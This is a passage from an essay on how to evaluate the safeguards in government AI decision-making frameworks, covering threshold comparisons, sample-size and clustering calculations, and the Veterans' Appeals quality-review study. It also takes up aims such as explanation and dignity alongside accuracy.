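Several years of earlier data would reveal this problem. The public inventory has no error rates, so to get this data for the American deadline, an evaluator would have to find old case files and have someone check the decisions. The evaluator should also group systems by how agencies classified them well before the deadline. Otherwise, an agency could improve the apparent results by moving its worst system out of the covered group.

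### Either side of a threshold

Some rules apply only above a certain score. In Canada, for example, a system that scores just over 50% on the impact assessment faces stricter requirements than one that scores just under. Systems that score 49% and 52% are probably quite similar, so if those that score 52% make fewer wrongful decisions, the stricter requirements are a likely explanation.

The main threat to the comparison is that officials know where the threshold is. Departments that add a point or two of mitigation to stay below it may be the less careful ones. The evaluator can check for this by counting the systems just below and just above the threshold. If 12 systems score between 47% and 50% and only two score between 51% and 54%, officials have probably been adjusting the scores, and the comparison is unreliable.

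The small number of published assessments is a bigger practical problem in Canada, because at most a handful fall near any threshold. This design would not work for the US high-impact category, which has no score.

Thresholds for individual cases are more promising. If an agency requires a second reviewer for any overpayment above $10,000, it may have thousands of cases between $9,000 and $11,000 for an evaluator to compare. The evaluator would still have to check whether caseworkers were keeping amounts just under the limit. The result would apply only to cases near the limit, so it might not show how well a second review works for an overpayment of $50,000.

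### How many cases a study needs

Suppose an agency makes wrongful decisions in 5% of cases and hopes that a safeguard will reduce this to 4%. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each case is independent, the number needed in each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

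The first two numbers come from the 5% and 80% standards, and the middle part measures how much results vary by chance.

Cases from the same office are not independent, though, because they share managers, staff and local habits. An intra-office correlation of 0.02 means that offices' true error rates typically differ from the 5% average by about three percentage points. If the evaluator checks 200 cases in each office, she has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.02, or 4.98, which brings it to about 33,500 cases and 168 offices per group.

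Larger effects are much easier to detect:

| Fall in wrongful decisions | Cases per group if independent | Offices per group, with 200 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 4% | 6,700 | 168 |
| From 5% to 3% | 1,500 | 38 |
| From 5% to 2.5% | 900 | 23 |

Checking more cases in each office helps little. With 2,000 cases per office instead of 200, the evaluator would still need 138 offices in each group to detect the fall from 5% to 4%. Adding offices helps more, as does measuring each office before and after the change, because lasting differences between offices then largely cancel out.

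Somebody also has to judge which decisions were wrong. If an expert needs an hour for each case, checking the 67,000 cases in both groups would take one person about 37 years. Successful appeals are easier to count, but they miss people who never appealed. The count can also be misleading if the safeguard is a letter explaining how to appeal, because the letter could increase successful appeals even if the agency made no more mistakes.

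### Why single safeguards are easier to test

A framework usually applies to a whole agency, and there are not many agencies. If the US government randomly assigned 12 large agencies to follow a framework and 12 to carry on without it, an evaluator could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in wrongful decisions from 5% to about 2%, even with unlimited cases to check. This assumes the same correlation within agencies as within the offices above. Real agencies probably differ from one another more than offices do, in which case the effect would have to be even larger to be detected.

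An agency can often assign a single safeguard case by case. If the cases are independent, a study to detect a fall from 5% to 4% then needs about 13,500 cases in total instead of 67,000, and they can all come from one agency.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, almost by accident made it possible to measure the effect of its quality review. From 2003 to 2016, it randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for a team of lawyers to check for legal errors before issuing them. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the selected decisions with the rest, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the appeals court sent decisions back.

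No AI was involved, but having a second person check decisions is much like the human review that AI frameworks require. The study also offers an explanation for the failure. The board used the same reviews to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, so finding more errors would have made it look worse. It reported that 91–95% of decisions were accurate. Yet the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the decisions that reviewers had found free of errors and veterans then appealed, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. Veterans presumably appeal the more doubtful decisions, so this is not the board's overall error rate, but it suggests that the reviewers were very lenient.

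Someone evaluating a whole framework might have missed all this. If the board's review had been one of ten required steps, a disappointing overall result could have meant that the review failed, that staff skipped the other nine steps, or that one step improved the result while another worsened it.

Testing safeguards one at a time has a drawback too, because some may work only in combination. A bias test is of little use if the person who receives the result can't change the system. An evaluator could partly address this by randomly assigning offices to four groups: one with only the test, one with only a manager who has authority to act, one with both and one with neither. But finding out whether the two work better together takes roughly four times as many cases as detecting an effect of the same size from either one. It seems sensible to start with the safeguards that agencies rely on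 most, such as human review, then try combinations of those that show some effect.

### Aims other than fewer mistakes

Some people would object that these studies measure the wrong thing. A person who loses a benefit may be entitled to know why, even if the decision was correct and the explanation changes nothing. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw similarly argued in 1976 that American courts' focus on accuracy neglected other concerns of due process, such as dignity, transparency and social trust. On this view, a trial that found no effect on errors would not justify dropping an agency's explanations, just as it would not justify abolishing public hearings.

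*Evaluation as Due Process* argues that accuracy is not enough and that agencies should measure other aims as well. The IRS already tracks whether its phone advice is timely and accessible as well as correct, and whether callers are satisfied. A benefits agency could similarly check whether claimants understand their rights and can get through the process.

This answers much of the objection well. Suppose a new letter leaves wrongful decisions at 5%, but the share of claimants who can correctly say why their payment stopped rises from 20% to 70%. The letter has achieved its purpose, but an evaluator who counted only errors would have called it a failure. If the share had stayed at 20%, the agency would have been sending letters without really explaining its decisions, and someone who values explanations for their own sake should want to know that.

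Measurement can't settle how much an explanation is worth. If an agency could spend the same money on either explaining every decision or preventing 50 wrongful ones, its choice would depend on values as well as evidence. Agencies should therefore state a safeguard's aims before testing it. Otherwise, an agency that promised fewer wrongful decisions could respond to a disappointing result by saying that the safeguard had always been meant to protect people's dignity.
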